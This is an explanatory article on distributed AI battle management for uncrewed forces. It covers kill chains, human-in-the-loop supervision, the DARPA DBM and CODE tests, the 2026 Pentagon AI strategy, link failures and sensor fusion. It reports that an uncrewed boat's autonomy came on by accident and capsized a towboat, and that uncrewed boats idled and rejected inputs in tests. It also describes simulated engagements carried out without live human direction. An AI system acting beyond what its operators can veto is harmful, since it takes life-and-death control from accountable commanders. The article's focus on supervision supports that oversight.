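# Distributed AI battle management for uncrewed ground, air and sea forces, and the human supervision it requires

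## What a distributed battle management system is

A distributed AI battle management system is software that runs across many vehicles and command posts and helps a military force direct a fight. It combines the force's sensor data into a shared picture, proposes plans, and divides tasks among uncrewed systems. These are ground, air, surface and underwater vehicles with nobody aboard, whether remotely piloted or self-steering. As of December 2026, armed forces and companies have tested or fielded many parts of such a system separately, but a complete one spanning land, air and sea is still a goal. A recurring difficulty is that the software can recommend or act faster than a person can check it, while commanders remain answerable for the result.

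### The basic terms

In an invented example, a small force has to hold a harbour until a convoy sails. It has an uncrewed aircraft with a camera, an armed uncrewed ground vehicle guarding a road junction behind the town, and an uncrewed surface vessel with four missiles a few kilometres offshore. One officer in a command post supervises all three. The aircraft's camera picks up a truck on the coast road that looks like a mobile missile launcher.

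The steps from finding a target to assessing a strike are called a kill chain. American doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The aircraft has already found the truck. Fixing means establishing its position precisely enough to act on. Tracking means following it as it moves, and the software's running estimate of its position, motion and identity is called a track. In targeting, someone confirms that the truck is a launcher worth hitting and picks a weapon. The ground vehicle would have to leave the junction open to drive within range, while the vessel could fire at once but would use missiles the convoy may need later. Engaging means firing the weapon, and assessing means taking a second look with the aircraft to see whether the launcher still works.

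Battle management is deciding, as the battle unfolds, which unit or system does what, when and with what support. Here it means choosing the vessel over the ground vehicle, keeping the aircraft overhead for the second look, and finding something else to watch the northern approach in the meantime. Command and control is a commander's authority over forces and the means of exercising it. The officer might have authority to strike launchers on the open road but have to ask a superior about anything close to a house. The means are the radios, screens and staff. Software can do much of the battle management without holding any of the authority.

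The decision cycle is the time a person or machine takes to observe, interpret, decide and act. Suppose the launcher's crew needs six minutes to stop, fire and drive away, and the defenders need eight minutes to hit it: five for sensing, transmission and missile flight, and three for the officer to decide. The strike arrives after the launcher has left. If better software cuts the five minutes to two, the total falls to five and the strike arrives in time. The officer's three minutes now make up more than half of the cycle, so anyone trying to shorten it further will look there first. Real weapons create the same pressure to decide faster. *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, notes that fast weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to work out which defences are available and to choose one.

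Three phrases describe where the person stands in relation to the shot:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage until a person approves. The crew of a remotely piloted Reaper aircraft works this way, since the missile leaves the wing only on their command.
- With a human on the loop, the system may engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships, in its automatic mode, tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor orders it to hold.
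- With a human out of the loop, the system engages with no person able to stop it in time. A naval mine that detonates when a passing hull disturbs its sensor is an old and simple case.

These are working definitions, and US policy has its own legal wording for supervised weapons. Which one applies depends on circumstances as much as on design. If the vessel in the harbour scene gives two seconds' warning before firing, or if its radio link drops, the officer goes from being on the loop to being out of it, even though the software is unchanged.

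### Central and distributed control

In a central system, all three machines send what they sense to one headquarters. The headquarters builds the picture, compares options for the whole force and sends each machine an order. The advantages are a single picture, a single plan and one place from which the officer can see and stop everything.

In a distributed system, the nodes share the planning. A node is any vehicle, sensor or command post that runs part of the battle management software. Each node keeps its own copy of the battlefield picture, exchanges updates with whichever neighbours it can reach, and works out its part of the job. The vessel's computer might compare its own shot with the ground vehicle's and offer to attack the launcher, and the ground vehicle would stay at its junction. Sharing the planning does not by itself give the machines more freedom to fire, because where the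 computing happens and who holds the authority to fire are separate choices. Nodes can plan among themselves but wait for an officer's approval before firing, and a vessel can be allowed to fire on its own even if a headquarters does all the planning.

Battle management is usually distributed because of jamming, in which an enemy blocks radio signals with noise. A central planner needs a working link in both directions to receive sensor data and send orders, and a vehicle that loses either direction stops getting up-to-date orders. The headquarters is also a target. One missile or successful cyberattack can knock out planning for the entire force, whereas losing one node out of thirty in a distributed system removes roughly the work that node was doing.

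A larger force also makes a distributed system more useful, because every added vehicle sends more video and status reports to the same headquarters and waits in the same queue for its orders. Assigning jobs to many vehicles requires software, but the software doesn't have to be distributed. There are six ways to hand three jobs to three vehicles, one each, and more than 3.6 million ways to hand ten jobs to ten, and a central computer can search those combinations well.

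Distribution has drawbacks. In the harbour example, suppose jamming cuts the link between the vessel and the ground vehicle while both have the launcher in their pictures. Both may fire, wasting a missile the convoy needed, or each may hold fire because it expects the other to shoot. Even when this doesn't happen, a node planning from partial information will often make worse choices than a headquarters that can see the whole force. Every node also needs its own computer and software, which adds expense and gives an enemy more machines to capture or break into. Testers have many more combinations of working and broken links to consider.

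Distribution creates a different problem for the supervisor. A distributed system is built to keep working after losing its headquarters, which would tend to stop a central system. This is also dangerous, because if the officer realises that the truck is an ambulance and sends a cancellation, it may reach only two of the three nodes, and the third may carry on.

Practical designs therefore tend to mix the two, with a headquarters planning while the links hold and the nodes adapting when they fail.

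### DARPA's Distributed Battle Management programme

The idea became a funded programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. On 21 February 2014, DARPA (2014) asked industry for proposals under the name Distributed Battle Management. It reasoned that American forces were moving towards networks of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, weapons, sensors and jammers that commanders could combine in many ways, which made choosing a combination harder. Battle managers often had no automated help with that choice, and DARPA expected a capable enemy to degrade or deny the links needed for coordination. Plenty of planning algorithms already existed, but programme manager Craig Lawrence wanted to go beyond them because many "assume assured communications in the tactical environment".

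DARPA set out to build decision aids into each aircraft's onboard software to help pilots and airborne battle managers plan, control and understand the fight. According to DARPA's programme page, *DBM*, the first phase covered the algorithms and the design of the human-machine interfaces. In the second phase, a team would build an integrated system and demonstrate it in large simulations and live flights. The programme covered air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, so it did not coordinate uncrewed ground vehicles or ships.

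Defense Media Network's *Distributed Battle Management* retells a scenario that came with the solicitation. An E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a Navy radar aircraft that carries battle managers, is working with two F-35 fighters and an uncrewed aircraft whose infrared search-and-track sensor detects other aircraft by their heat. The enemy is nearly as strong as the United States. Its jamming has made the E-2D's radar useless and blocked the tactical data links between the aircraft, as well as the satellite link people were using to control the uncrewed one.

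The software first places the uncrewed aircraft where it can still communicate but enemy fighters cannot easily reach it. The aircraft holds its orbit there without a pilot and responds to whatever approaches. Its sensor then detects two incoming enemy fighters. Software aboard the E-2D fuses the infrared data to locate, identify and track them, which restores some of what the radar had provided. A decision aid shows the battle manager the possible pairings of aircraft and weapons, each with its likelihood of success, its risk and its effect on the rest of the mission. The two F-35s are chosen. Software in their cockpits helps the pilots keep a common picture, acquire and identify the targets, launch, and assess the result. It also recommends a "forward pass", in which one F-35 releases the missile and the other takes over control of it, to improve the fighters' chance of surviving and the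 missile's chance of hitting.

This story depends on some communication surviving, because the infrared data has to get from the uncrewed aircraft to the E-2D. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA releases solicitation for DBM program to plan air battles* describes the condition as limited communications, without data links or satellites, which is much less severe than a total loss of communications. It is also unclear who makes the choice. Defense Media Network writes at one point that the battle manager selects the aircraft and weapons with the software's help, and shortly afterwards that the software selects the two F-35s. Both descriptions fit a manager who accepts the first option on the screen, and an observer would find it hard to tell that manager from one who had weighed all the options.

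The scenario has six aircraft, including the enemy's. DARPA wanted software that could handle far more, and the flight tests achieved a modest part of that goal. BAE Systems was the contractor, and its software for the first test included a planning tool called the Anti-Access Real-time Mission Management System. *Flight test demos semi-autonomous software in contested environments* (Iriarte, February 2018) reported that DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory had completed an 11-day test with seven live flights. BAE Systems said some runs mixed live and simulated elements and others were entirely simulated.

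The program then held three virtual test events and one more live flight event, at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) describes the final demonstration, in April 2019, in which two fighter pilots planned a strike on ground targets together with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while enemy aircraft opposed them. BAE did not state how many of the vehicles were real aircraft and how many were simulated. It also did not report how often the software's plans succeeded, how they compared with plans the pilots would have made unaided, or how severe the jamming was. The tests are fair evidence that the decision aids could run in flight and that pilots could plan with them, but much weaker evidence of how well the aids would perform in a war. The account also comes from the company that built them.

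The programme was over by September 2020, and parts of it went elsewhere. BAE lists a tool for sharing information across a team with poor communication links, another for matching weapons and sensors to targets, and route-planning software. Some of these went into a DARPA programme called System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation. In that programme's flight tests, Lockheed Martin (2018) used new integration software to pass data between a ground station and several aircraft. A parallel effort called CODE aimed to upgrade existing uncrewed aircraft so that they could work together "with minimal supervision", according to its manager, Jean-Charles Ledé (quoted in DARPA, 2018).

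Defense Advancement's *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a more recent demonstration in which a battle manager in the back of an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets. The L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets. The demonstration used real aircraft with simulated weapons and mission systems.

### The larger American networks

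Two much larger American efforts are often discussed under the same heading. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services into one network. The services had traditionally built their own, mostly incompatible command networks, which slowed decisions and duplicated work. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the plan's name to include allies. The Advanced Battle Management System is the Air Force's contribution to the plan. According to the National Academies, the system grew partly out of a cancelled project to replace the JSTARS radar aircraft, and by 2022 there was "some confusion as to what it actually is". It was both a concept and an initiative to field equipment, and people also used its name for the whole joint plan, overlooking the separate work of the Army and Navy.

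Like DARPA's programme, the joint plan is meant to give commanders near the fighting the same picture of the battle and the same power to decide as a distant headquarters. Distributed battle management needs a network that carries data everywhere, but it also needs a way to turn that data into proposed plans and assign tasks to vehicles.

Other countries have similar ambitions. The National Academies, drawing on research by the China specialist Elsa Kania, reported that China's military and defence industry were investing significantly in robotics, autonomy and other uses of AI, and closely following trends abroad. According to a Center for Naval Analyses study quoted in the same report, Russian strategists highly value "information dominance on the battlefield". This evidence shows intent and spending as of about 2021, but does not establish that either country had a working system of the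 kind DARPA described.

### The institutional position in late 2026

The United States now explicitly aims to use AI for battle management. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) names seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry is for simulation. Each project had to show something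 to its intended users within six months, by early July 2026.

In the strategy, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute. The published text contains no rule about which of an agent's recommendations a person must approve, though other policy covers this for weapons and the memorandum's classified annexes may contain such rules. The department will measure these projects by speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but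 the published text includes no comparable measure of how well people supervise them.

The organisation meant to bring uncrewed forces together is less settled. In April 2026 Hegseth was still promising Congress a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing major command (DefenseScoop, *Hegseth*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill proposed a full command for robot warfare under a four-star officer (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct forces from all the services (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). He also wants it to have "service-like authorities", so that the people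 who buy and adapt the machines work alongside the people who fight with them (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service is to set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The command is still a plan. The team behind it, Project Agincourt, is led by Owen West, its chief executive, who is on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, its chief operating officer, a Navy SEAL senior chief. On 30 November the two men issued a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They intend to confer with Congress on the new authorities by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by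 1 October 2027.

A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that without it the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which suggests a smaller version could still go ahead. The start-up funds also depend on a budget reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cancian (2026) expected all of Hegseth's September initiatives to take a long time.

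The mission statement in the November memo is mostly about building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and it does not mention battle management software. That software is being developed under Agent Network and separate projects such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is meant to turn one operator's order into tasks for many different vehicles. The Pentagon is therefore planning a headquarters for uncrewed forces while other offices work on the software to direct them, and it has not yet made public how the two will work together.

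## How the parts are connected, and what happens when links fail

The links between vehicles and command posts differ widely in speed and can fail at any time, so designers of battle management software tend to divide the work into layers and give each decision to the lowest layer with enough information to make it. Software aboard the vehicle then makes the urgent decisions, and only slower ones depend on the links.

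### The four layers

A common design divides the system into control software on each vehicle, cooperation within a group of vehicles, coordination between groups, and a human command post. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude. Fast vehicles need quicker updates than slow ones.

| Layer | Data it sends up | Orders that come down to it | How often | Delay it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
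| Vehicle control | Position, fuel, faults, sensor data | Route, speed, where to point the sensor | Tens to hundreds of corrections a second on board; new orders every few seconds | Hundredths of a second on board; seconds for a new route |
| Within a group | Tracks, ammunition, progress on tasks | Tasks, areas, limits | Every one to ten seconds | A few seconds |
| Between groups | Summaries, losses, requests for help | Aims, priorities, permissions | Every ten seconds to every few minutes | Up to a few minutes |
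| Command post | Reports to higher headquarters | The mission and the limits of its authority | Every hour or so | Many minutes |

Software can turn a commander's general order into tasks for individual vehicles. One example is the prototype interface from CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), DARPA's programme for teams of uncrewed aircraft. In DARPA's example, the commander circles some aircraft on a screen, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area". The software forms the sub-team, divides the search among its members and gives their earlier tasks to the remaining aircraft. Depending on rules set before the mission, it either carries out the new plan at once or waits for approval. According to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, the aircraft were also to keep evaluating their own condition and surroundings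 and send recommendations to a supervisor, who would approve or reject them.

Unlike most orders, a cancellation can't tolerate even a short delay on the way down. If the officer in the harbour example learns that the truck is an ambulance, the cancellation has to travel from the top layer to the vessel's missile launcher, at the bottom, before the launcher fires. The officer's veto window is the time between first seeing the planned shot and the last moment anyone can stop it, and every relay and queue along the route shortens that window.

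People close to a vehicle may also need to override it, as an accident at a California marina in June 2025 showed. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes support vessels towing uncrewed boats out to sea for a test with their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled its safety lock, and the autonomy software came on. The software had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible under tow. The boat sped off, swerved across the towboat's path and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the uncrewed boat, was thrown into the water but not seriously injured. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

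### One hub, several hubs or none

In the simplest arrangement, each vehicle in a force of, say, thirty has a link to one hub, which does the planning and relays all messages. A broken link isolates one vehicle. If the hub fails, all thirty lose their planner and their contact with one another, although each can still steer itself.

If three regional hubs each serve ten vehicles, the loss of one hub affects ten vehicles. They may be able to join another hub in range, but that hub then has twice as many vehicles to serve. If the link between two hubs breaks and there is no route through the third, both groups keep working normally inside their own areas, but each gradually loses track of what the other is doing.

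A peer-to-peer network has no hub. Each vehicle usually reaches only a few others directly, so vehicles relay messages through their neighbours. When a vehicle fails, messages take another route and the force loses only that vehicle's work. But if it was the only link between two parts of the network, its loss splits the force into two groups that both carry on planning. Relaying also uses capacity, because a message that crosses three links on a shared radio channel occupies the channel three times.

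The US Marine Corps is looking at this approach. According to Intelligence Community News' *USMC evaluates Ditto for Project Dynamis*, the software company Ditto announced in July 2026 that the Marines' Project Dynamis team would evaluate its product, which shares data over Bluetooth, peer-to-peer Wi-Fi or radios that form their own network. Judging by the title of Tucker (2026), *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, the aim is to avoid depending on distant data centres. The announcement gives no results.

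A network can also have a hub that its software designers didn't intend. Jeans reports in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed surface vessels drifting off California for almost an hour in August 2025. The boats all depended on one satellite network, however they shared out their planning. Capacity can be a problem even when nothing has failed. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to supply the data needed to control several boats and aircraft together. Marine Link, which carried the same Reuters investigation, quotes a Navy safety report's finding that Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

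### Links in the air, on land and at sea

Most short-range military radio needs a nearly clear line between two antennas, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. A standard approximation for the maximum range in kilometres is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. An aircraft at 3,000 metres can reach a 10-metre mast from about 240 kilometres away, but a small boat with its antenna 3 metres above the water can reach the same mast from only about 20 kilometres. The figures below are typical of published equipment, and weather, terrain and power change them a good deal.

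| Link | Typical range | Typical data rate | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to ground, direct radio | 100–250 km | Tens of kilobits a second for older tactical links; several megabits for video | Usually under 0.1 seconds |
| Ground vehicle to ground vehicle, direct radio | 1–10 km, less in towns and hills | Hundreds of kilobits to tens of megabits a second, shared | Usually under 0.1 seconds, plus a little for each relay |
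| Surface vessel, direct radio | 10–30 km | Similar to ground vehicles | Usually under 0.1 seconds |
| Surface vessel, by satellite | Almost anywhere with a clear sky | Kilobits to tens of megabits a second | About 0.03 seconds through low orbits, 0.25 through high ones |
| Underwater vehicle, by sound | 1–10 km | 0.1–10 kilobits a second | About 0.7 seconds per kilometre |

Aircraft make good relays for ground vehicles, which lose contact behind hills and buildings. Surface vessels can carry large antennas and plenty of power, but far from shore they rely on satellites or a passing aircraft.

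Underwater vehicles are much harder to supervise. Seawater absorbs the radio frequencies used for fast data within a few metres, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. At ten kilometres, a message and its reply take more than 13 seconds to travel, not counting the time the supervisor needs to decide. If the vehicle gives ten seconds' warning of an action, even an immediate veto would arrive too late to stop it.

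Acoustic links also carry little data. At five kilobits a second, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes 160 seconds to send, and even a two-megabit-per-second video stream would need 400 times the available capacity. Vehicles usually have to share the channel too. If a hub polls ten vehicles in turn, each five kilometres away, it waits over a minute in total for the sound to travel, so the first vehicle's report is a minute old when the last one arrives.

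Sending less data helps, but not enough to make continuous supervision practical for a vehicle that stays submerged. DARPA's *Semantically Aware ISR* asks for onboard software that would replace full surveillance data with compact summaries of what matters to the operator, cutting the volume by nearly a hundredfold. Even that would leave the two-megabit stream at about 20 kilobits a second, four times what this acoustic link can carry. The vehicle can surface to use radio or a satellite, but surfacing interrupts its work and makes it easier to see, so a supervisor normally checks it at scheduled contacts. The Navy planned for this by requiring its Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a common software design for its surface and underwater vehicles, to work with constant, intermittent or no communication during a mission, according to a contract notice republished by SAM Daily (2018).

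### Common interfaces and translation

Systems that are linked but use different data formats need software to translate between them. One radar may report a drone's latitude, longitude and height above sea level in feet, while another gives its distance and bearing from the radar and its height above ground in metres. Software can convert the second report into the first format, but it needs the radar's exact position and the height of the ground beneath the drone. Some conversions lose information. If one system sends "70% likely hostile" and the other accepts only "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile", the translator has to either send "hostile" and lose the doubt, or send "unknown" and lose the warning.

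A shared message format reduces the number of translators needed between different makers' systems. If twenty makers each use their own format, they need 380 one-way translators (20 × 19) to read one another's messages directly. With a common format they need 40, one in each direction for each maker.

The American services are standardising connections inside vehicles as well as between them. The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture defines how an aircraft connects to its mission software, which decides what the aircraft should do. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, explains that the architecture keeps this software separate from the safety-critical flight systems, so that the Air Force can update one without affecting the other's airworthiness. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands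 Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes semi-autonomous flight tests that paired two makers' aircraft with mission software from two other companies. Anduril's YFQ-44A later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a flight, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The Navy's maritime architecture has a similar purpose and uses interface definitions that the government owns, according to PEO USC (2024), the Navy office responsible for uncrewed vessels.

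The flight is good evidence that the connection inside the aircraft works, but it didn't test whether two aircraft running different software can divide a job between them. That also requires both sets of software to define a track, a task and a permission the same way.

#### Lattice at Falcon Peak 26.2

Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, is meant to connect systems from many makers. The Pentagon's counter-drone office, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, chose it as a common system in early 2026. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's director, said that testing had shown the need for such a system, and a colleague promised "a clear path to true interoperability" (Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*). In a text carried by Seapower (2026), Anduril reports that at a separate event, Lanternfish, Lattice took in tracks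 from another firm's sonar and passed the resulting picture to the Navy's command system with no custom software engineering on either side.

Falcon Peak 26.2 was a broader trial. US Northern Command ran the month-long exercise against small drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, finishing in late September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports that it was the first exercise in the series to use Lattice as its backbone. At least 20 companies took part, and they had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice. Robert Fletcher, who leads the proving ground's sensor team, said companies usually connect their equipment to a customer's copy of Lattice, but here the test organisation had its own. He said Lattice is supposed to standardise "plug-and-play" connection, which he thought was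 "the end goal".

The reports show that the organisers required a common connection and that many companies came to work with it. They don't give the number that connected successfully, the time each connection took, or the number of tracks that arrived late or went missing. According to Emery's *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG* (2026), exercise leaders gave a month's totals of 378 detections, 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one captured drone on the border, but these numbers don't measure Lattice's contribution. In Vincent's *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (2026), Ross said that common test standards now allowed fair comparisons between products and that his staff were still analysing each company's results.

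The setting was also fairly easy. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, Northern Command's director of operations, said the desert site had few buildings or radars to cause interference, and the next exercise will be in a city (Vincent (2026), in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). Falcon Peak tested sensors and weapons for stopping drones, not one system directing ground, air and sea vehicles together.

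Lattice belongs to Anduril, unlike the interfaces that the Air Force and Navy own, so other makers have to connect to a competitor's product. Choosing a common platform doesn't remove the need to translate data. When the U.S. Army selected Lattice and Palantir's Foundry for the shared data layer of its Next Generation Command and Control project, it also brought in another company, Raft, to supply tools for transforming data.

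### When a link fails

A node first has to detect the failure. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that each side sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the software declares the link lost. Suppose a heartbeat goes out every second and one in ten is lost at random. A rule of three misses in a row would raise a false alarm about every 18 minutes, while a rule of five would do so about every 31 hours but take two seconds longer to notice a real failure. Actual losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a vehicle passes behind a hill, so false alarms would be more common. Links can also fail in only one direction. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of the last message received, so that each side can tell whether its own messages are getting through.

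When a vehicle stops transmitting, the command post can't tell whether it has been destroyed or its radio has broken, so it shouldn't immediately give the vehicle's task to another. Underwater vehicles are normally silent, so the alarm has to be triggered by a missed scheduled contact.

The vehicle then follows a default that people chose before the mission:

- It can return to base or to a place where contact is likely. This often saves the vehicle but abandons the task, and the route home may no longer be safe.
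- It can hold. A ground vehicle can stop, though it may block a road or fall into enemy hands, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and use fuel.
- It can continue within limits, such as finishing a search without leaving a set area or using weapons. This preserves the most useful work and requires the most trust in the software.

A boat that stops and holds its position can endanger others, although holding is often treated as the safe choice. During a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to Loizos (2025), in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, adds that the boats used Lattice, rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to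 other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The boats idled because they rejected inputs, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost their links, but boats that idle after losing a link would create the same hazard.

Permission to use weapons needs a separate limit. A node's delegated authority is what it may do without asking, and under which conditions. An expiry time that the node checks against its own clock can end this authority without a working link. Suppose the harbour officer authorises the vessel at 14:00 to strike launchers on the open road until 14:20. The link fails at 14:05, and at 14:07 the officer learns that the truck is an ambulance. The cancellation can't get through, so for 13 minutes the vessel can still fire and the officer can't stop it. After 14:20 the vessel may track targets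 but not attack them.

A shorter permission reduces that danger. If each one lasted two minutes and the command post renewed it every minute, no permission could outlive a cancellation by more than two minutes. But an outage of more than two minutes would leave the vessel unable to fire, and one like the Starlink failure would stop every vessel that depended on the service from firing. A two-minute permission is almost useless for an underwater vehicle that makes contact every four hours, so the commander has to grant it a long one or not let it attack by itself.

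When contact returns, two groups may have conflicting plans. A cautious reconciliation would go roughly like this:

1. Each side confirms the other's identity and compares clocks and plan numbers. If both were following plan 12 when the link failed, they need to exchange only the changes since then.
2. Cancellations and withdrawn permissions go first, because the link may fail again within seconds.
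3. Both sides report what they can't undo, such as missiles fired and vehicles lost.
4. The software keeps tasks that don't conflict. For the rest it applies a rule set beforehand or asks the officer.
5. The merged plan gets a new number and a start time, so that all the vehicles switch together. Any that haven't acknowledged it stay on their default behaviour.

In the fourth step, a person's cancellation has to outrank a later decision by the software. If the newest instruction always took priority, a strike that the officer cancelled at 14:07 would go ahead again once the cut-off group assigned it to another vehicle at 14:15. The need to send important data first is well established. BAE Systems' software for DARPA's Distributed Battle Management programme compresses and prioritises data for the periods when communication is available, according to Intelligence Community News' *BAE conducts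 flight tests of semi-autonomous software with DARPA, AFRL*.

### CODE's flight tests

CODE extended the third default, continuing within limits, from single vehicles to teams. DARPA (2019) explains that an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact with its operator previously reverted to its last programmed mission. Under CODE, aircraft that could still reach one another would share information and change the plan together as new targets or threats appeared. They could also recruit CODE-equipped aircraft from nearby friendly forces to replace losses.

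The work moved from simulation to flight. DARPA and two contractor teams first selected about 20 autonomous behaviours. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon then flew modified RQ-23 Tigershark aircraft in California, with CODE controlling their direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). DARPA chose Raytheon to complete the software.

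DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and GPS for extended periods. While facing simulated air defences, the aircraft kept searching for and engaging targets, including some that weren't in the original plan. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft over four runs. DARPA reported that they achieved their objectives without communications or GPS.

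This is credible evidence that a small team of aircraft can keep cooperating after losing contact with its commander. It is weaker evidence that the team could do so in combat, because the threats were virtual and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled the threats to match, but an aircraft flying ten times as fast covers ten times the distance during the same message delay. DARPA published no success rates for individual tasks and did not describe how the aircraft reconciled their plans with the commander's when contact returned.

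The tests also included simulated engagements "without live human direction". If the weapons had been real, the human would have been out of the loop, even if the commander had approved the rules before take-off. Naval Air Systems Command was due to take over the software when DARPA's part ended in 2019, and planned to make it available to the other services.

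## How machines build a shared picture

Aircraft that keep planning after losing contact with their commander, as CODE's did, need a usable picture of the battlefield. Merging a machine's own sensor data with its neighbours' reports can make that picture more accurate, but it can also lead the software to calculate a higher confidence than the evidence supports.

### From detection to track

In the harbour example, the aircraft's detection software draws a box around the truck in the camera image and attaches a class and a confidence, such as "launcher, 80%". The box gives only a direction. To turn it into a position, the software also needs the aircraft's own position and heading, and the distance to the truck, which it can work out from two cameras mounted side by side. The result, called a measurement, is a point on the map with an expected error.

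The software next decides whether the measurement belongs to an object it is already tracking, a step called association. It predicts where each tracked object should be, then compares the gap between prediction and measurement with the error it expects. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 metres for the truck's predicted position and 6 metres for the new measurement. About two-thirds of errors in any one direction are smaller than the standard deviation. The expected error in the gap is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 metres. A measurement 27 metres from the prediction is 2.3 times the expected error, so a cut-off of three would accept the match. A measurement much further away would start a new track.

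The software then updates the track by averaging the predicted and measured positions. It weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the more precise estimate counts for more. If the two errors are independent, the variance σ² of the result follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Here the measurement gets 74% of the weight, so the track moves 20 of the 27 metres towards it, and the standard deviation falls to 5.1 metres. Two independent estimates with standard deviations of 10 metres each would count equally and combine to give one of about 7.1 metres, the square root of 50, because 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. Further looks at the truck also raise or lower the confidence in its class. The node then sends its neighbours a short summary with the position, expected error, class and time.

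*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026) simulates this whole chain at sea. Three drones with stereo cameras tracked five floating containers and sent only each container's position and expected error to a surface vessel, which merged the drones' estimates. The drones' trackers never confused one container with another, whereas a simpler tracker that matched boxes in the image did so 46 times. The merged positions had a median error of 3.5 metres.

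### Double counting

The formula works only if the errors are independent, and in a network they often aren't. Suppose the aircraft's report, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, reaches the vessel four times: directly, through the ground vehicle, through the command post, and through both in turn. If the vessel's software treats the copies as independent, it divides the variance of 100 by four and reports a standard deviation of 5 metres, when the true figure is still 10. It would then calculate about a one-in-twenty chance that the estimate is more than 10 metres off along a given axis, when the real chance is almost one in three.

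False precision can also stop the software from matching a measurement to the correct track. If the claimed error is 5 metres instead of 10, the 27-metre gap between the measurement and the track is 3.5 times the expected error. The software therefore rejects the match and starts a second track, and the officer sees two launchers where there is only one.

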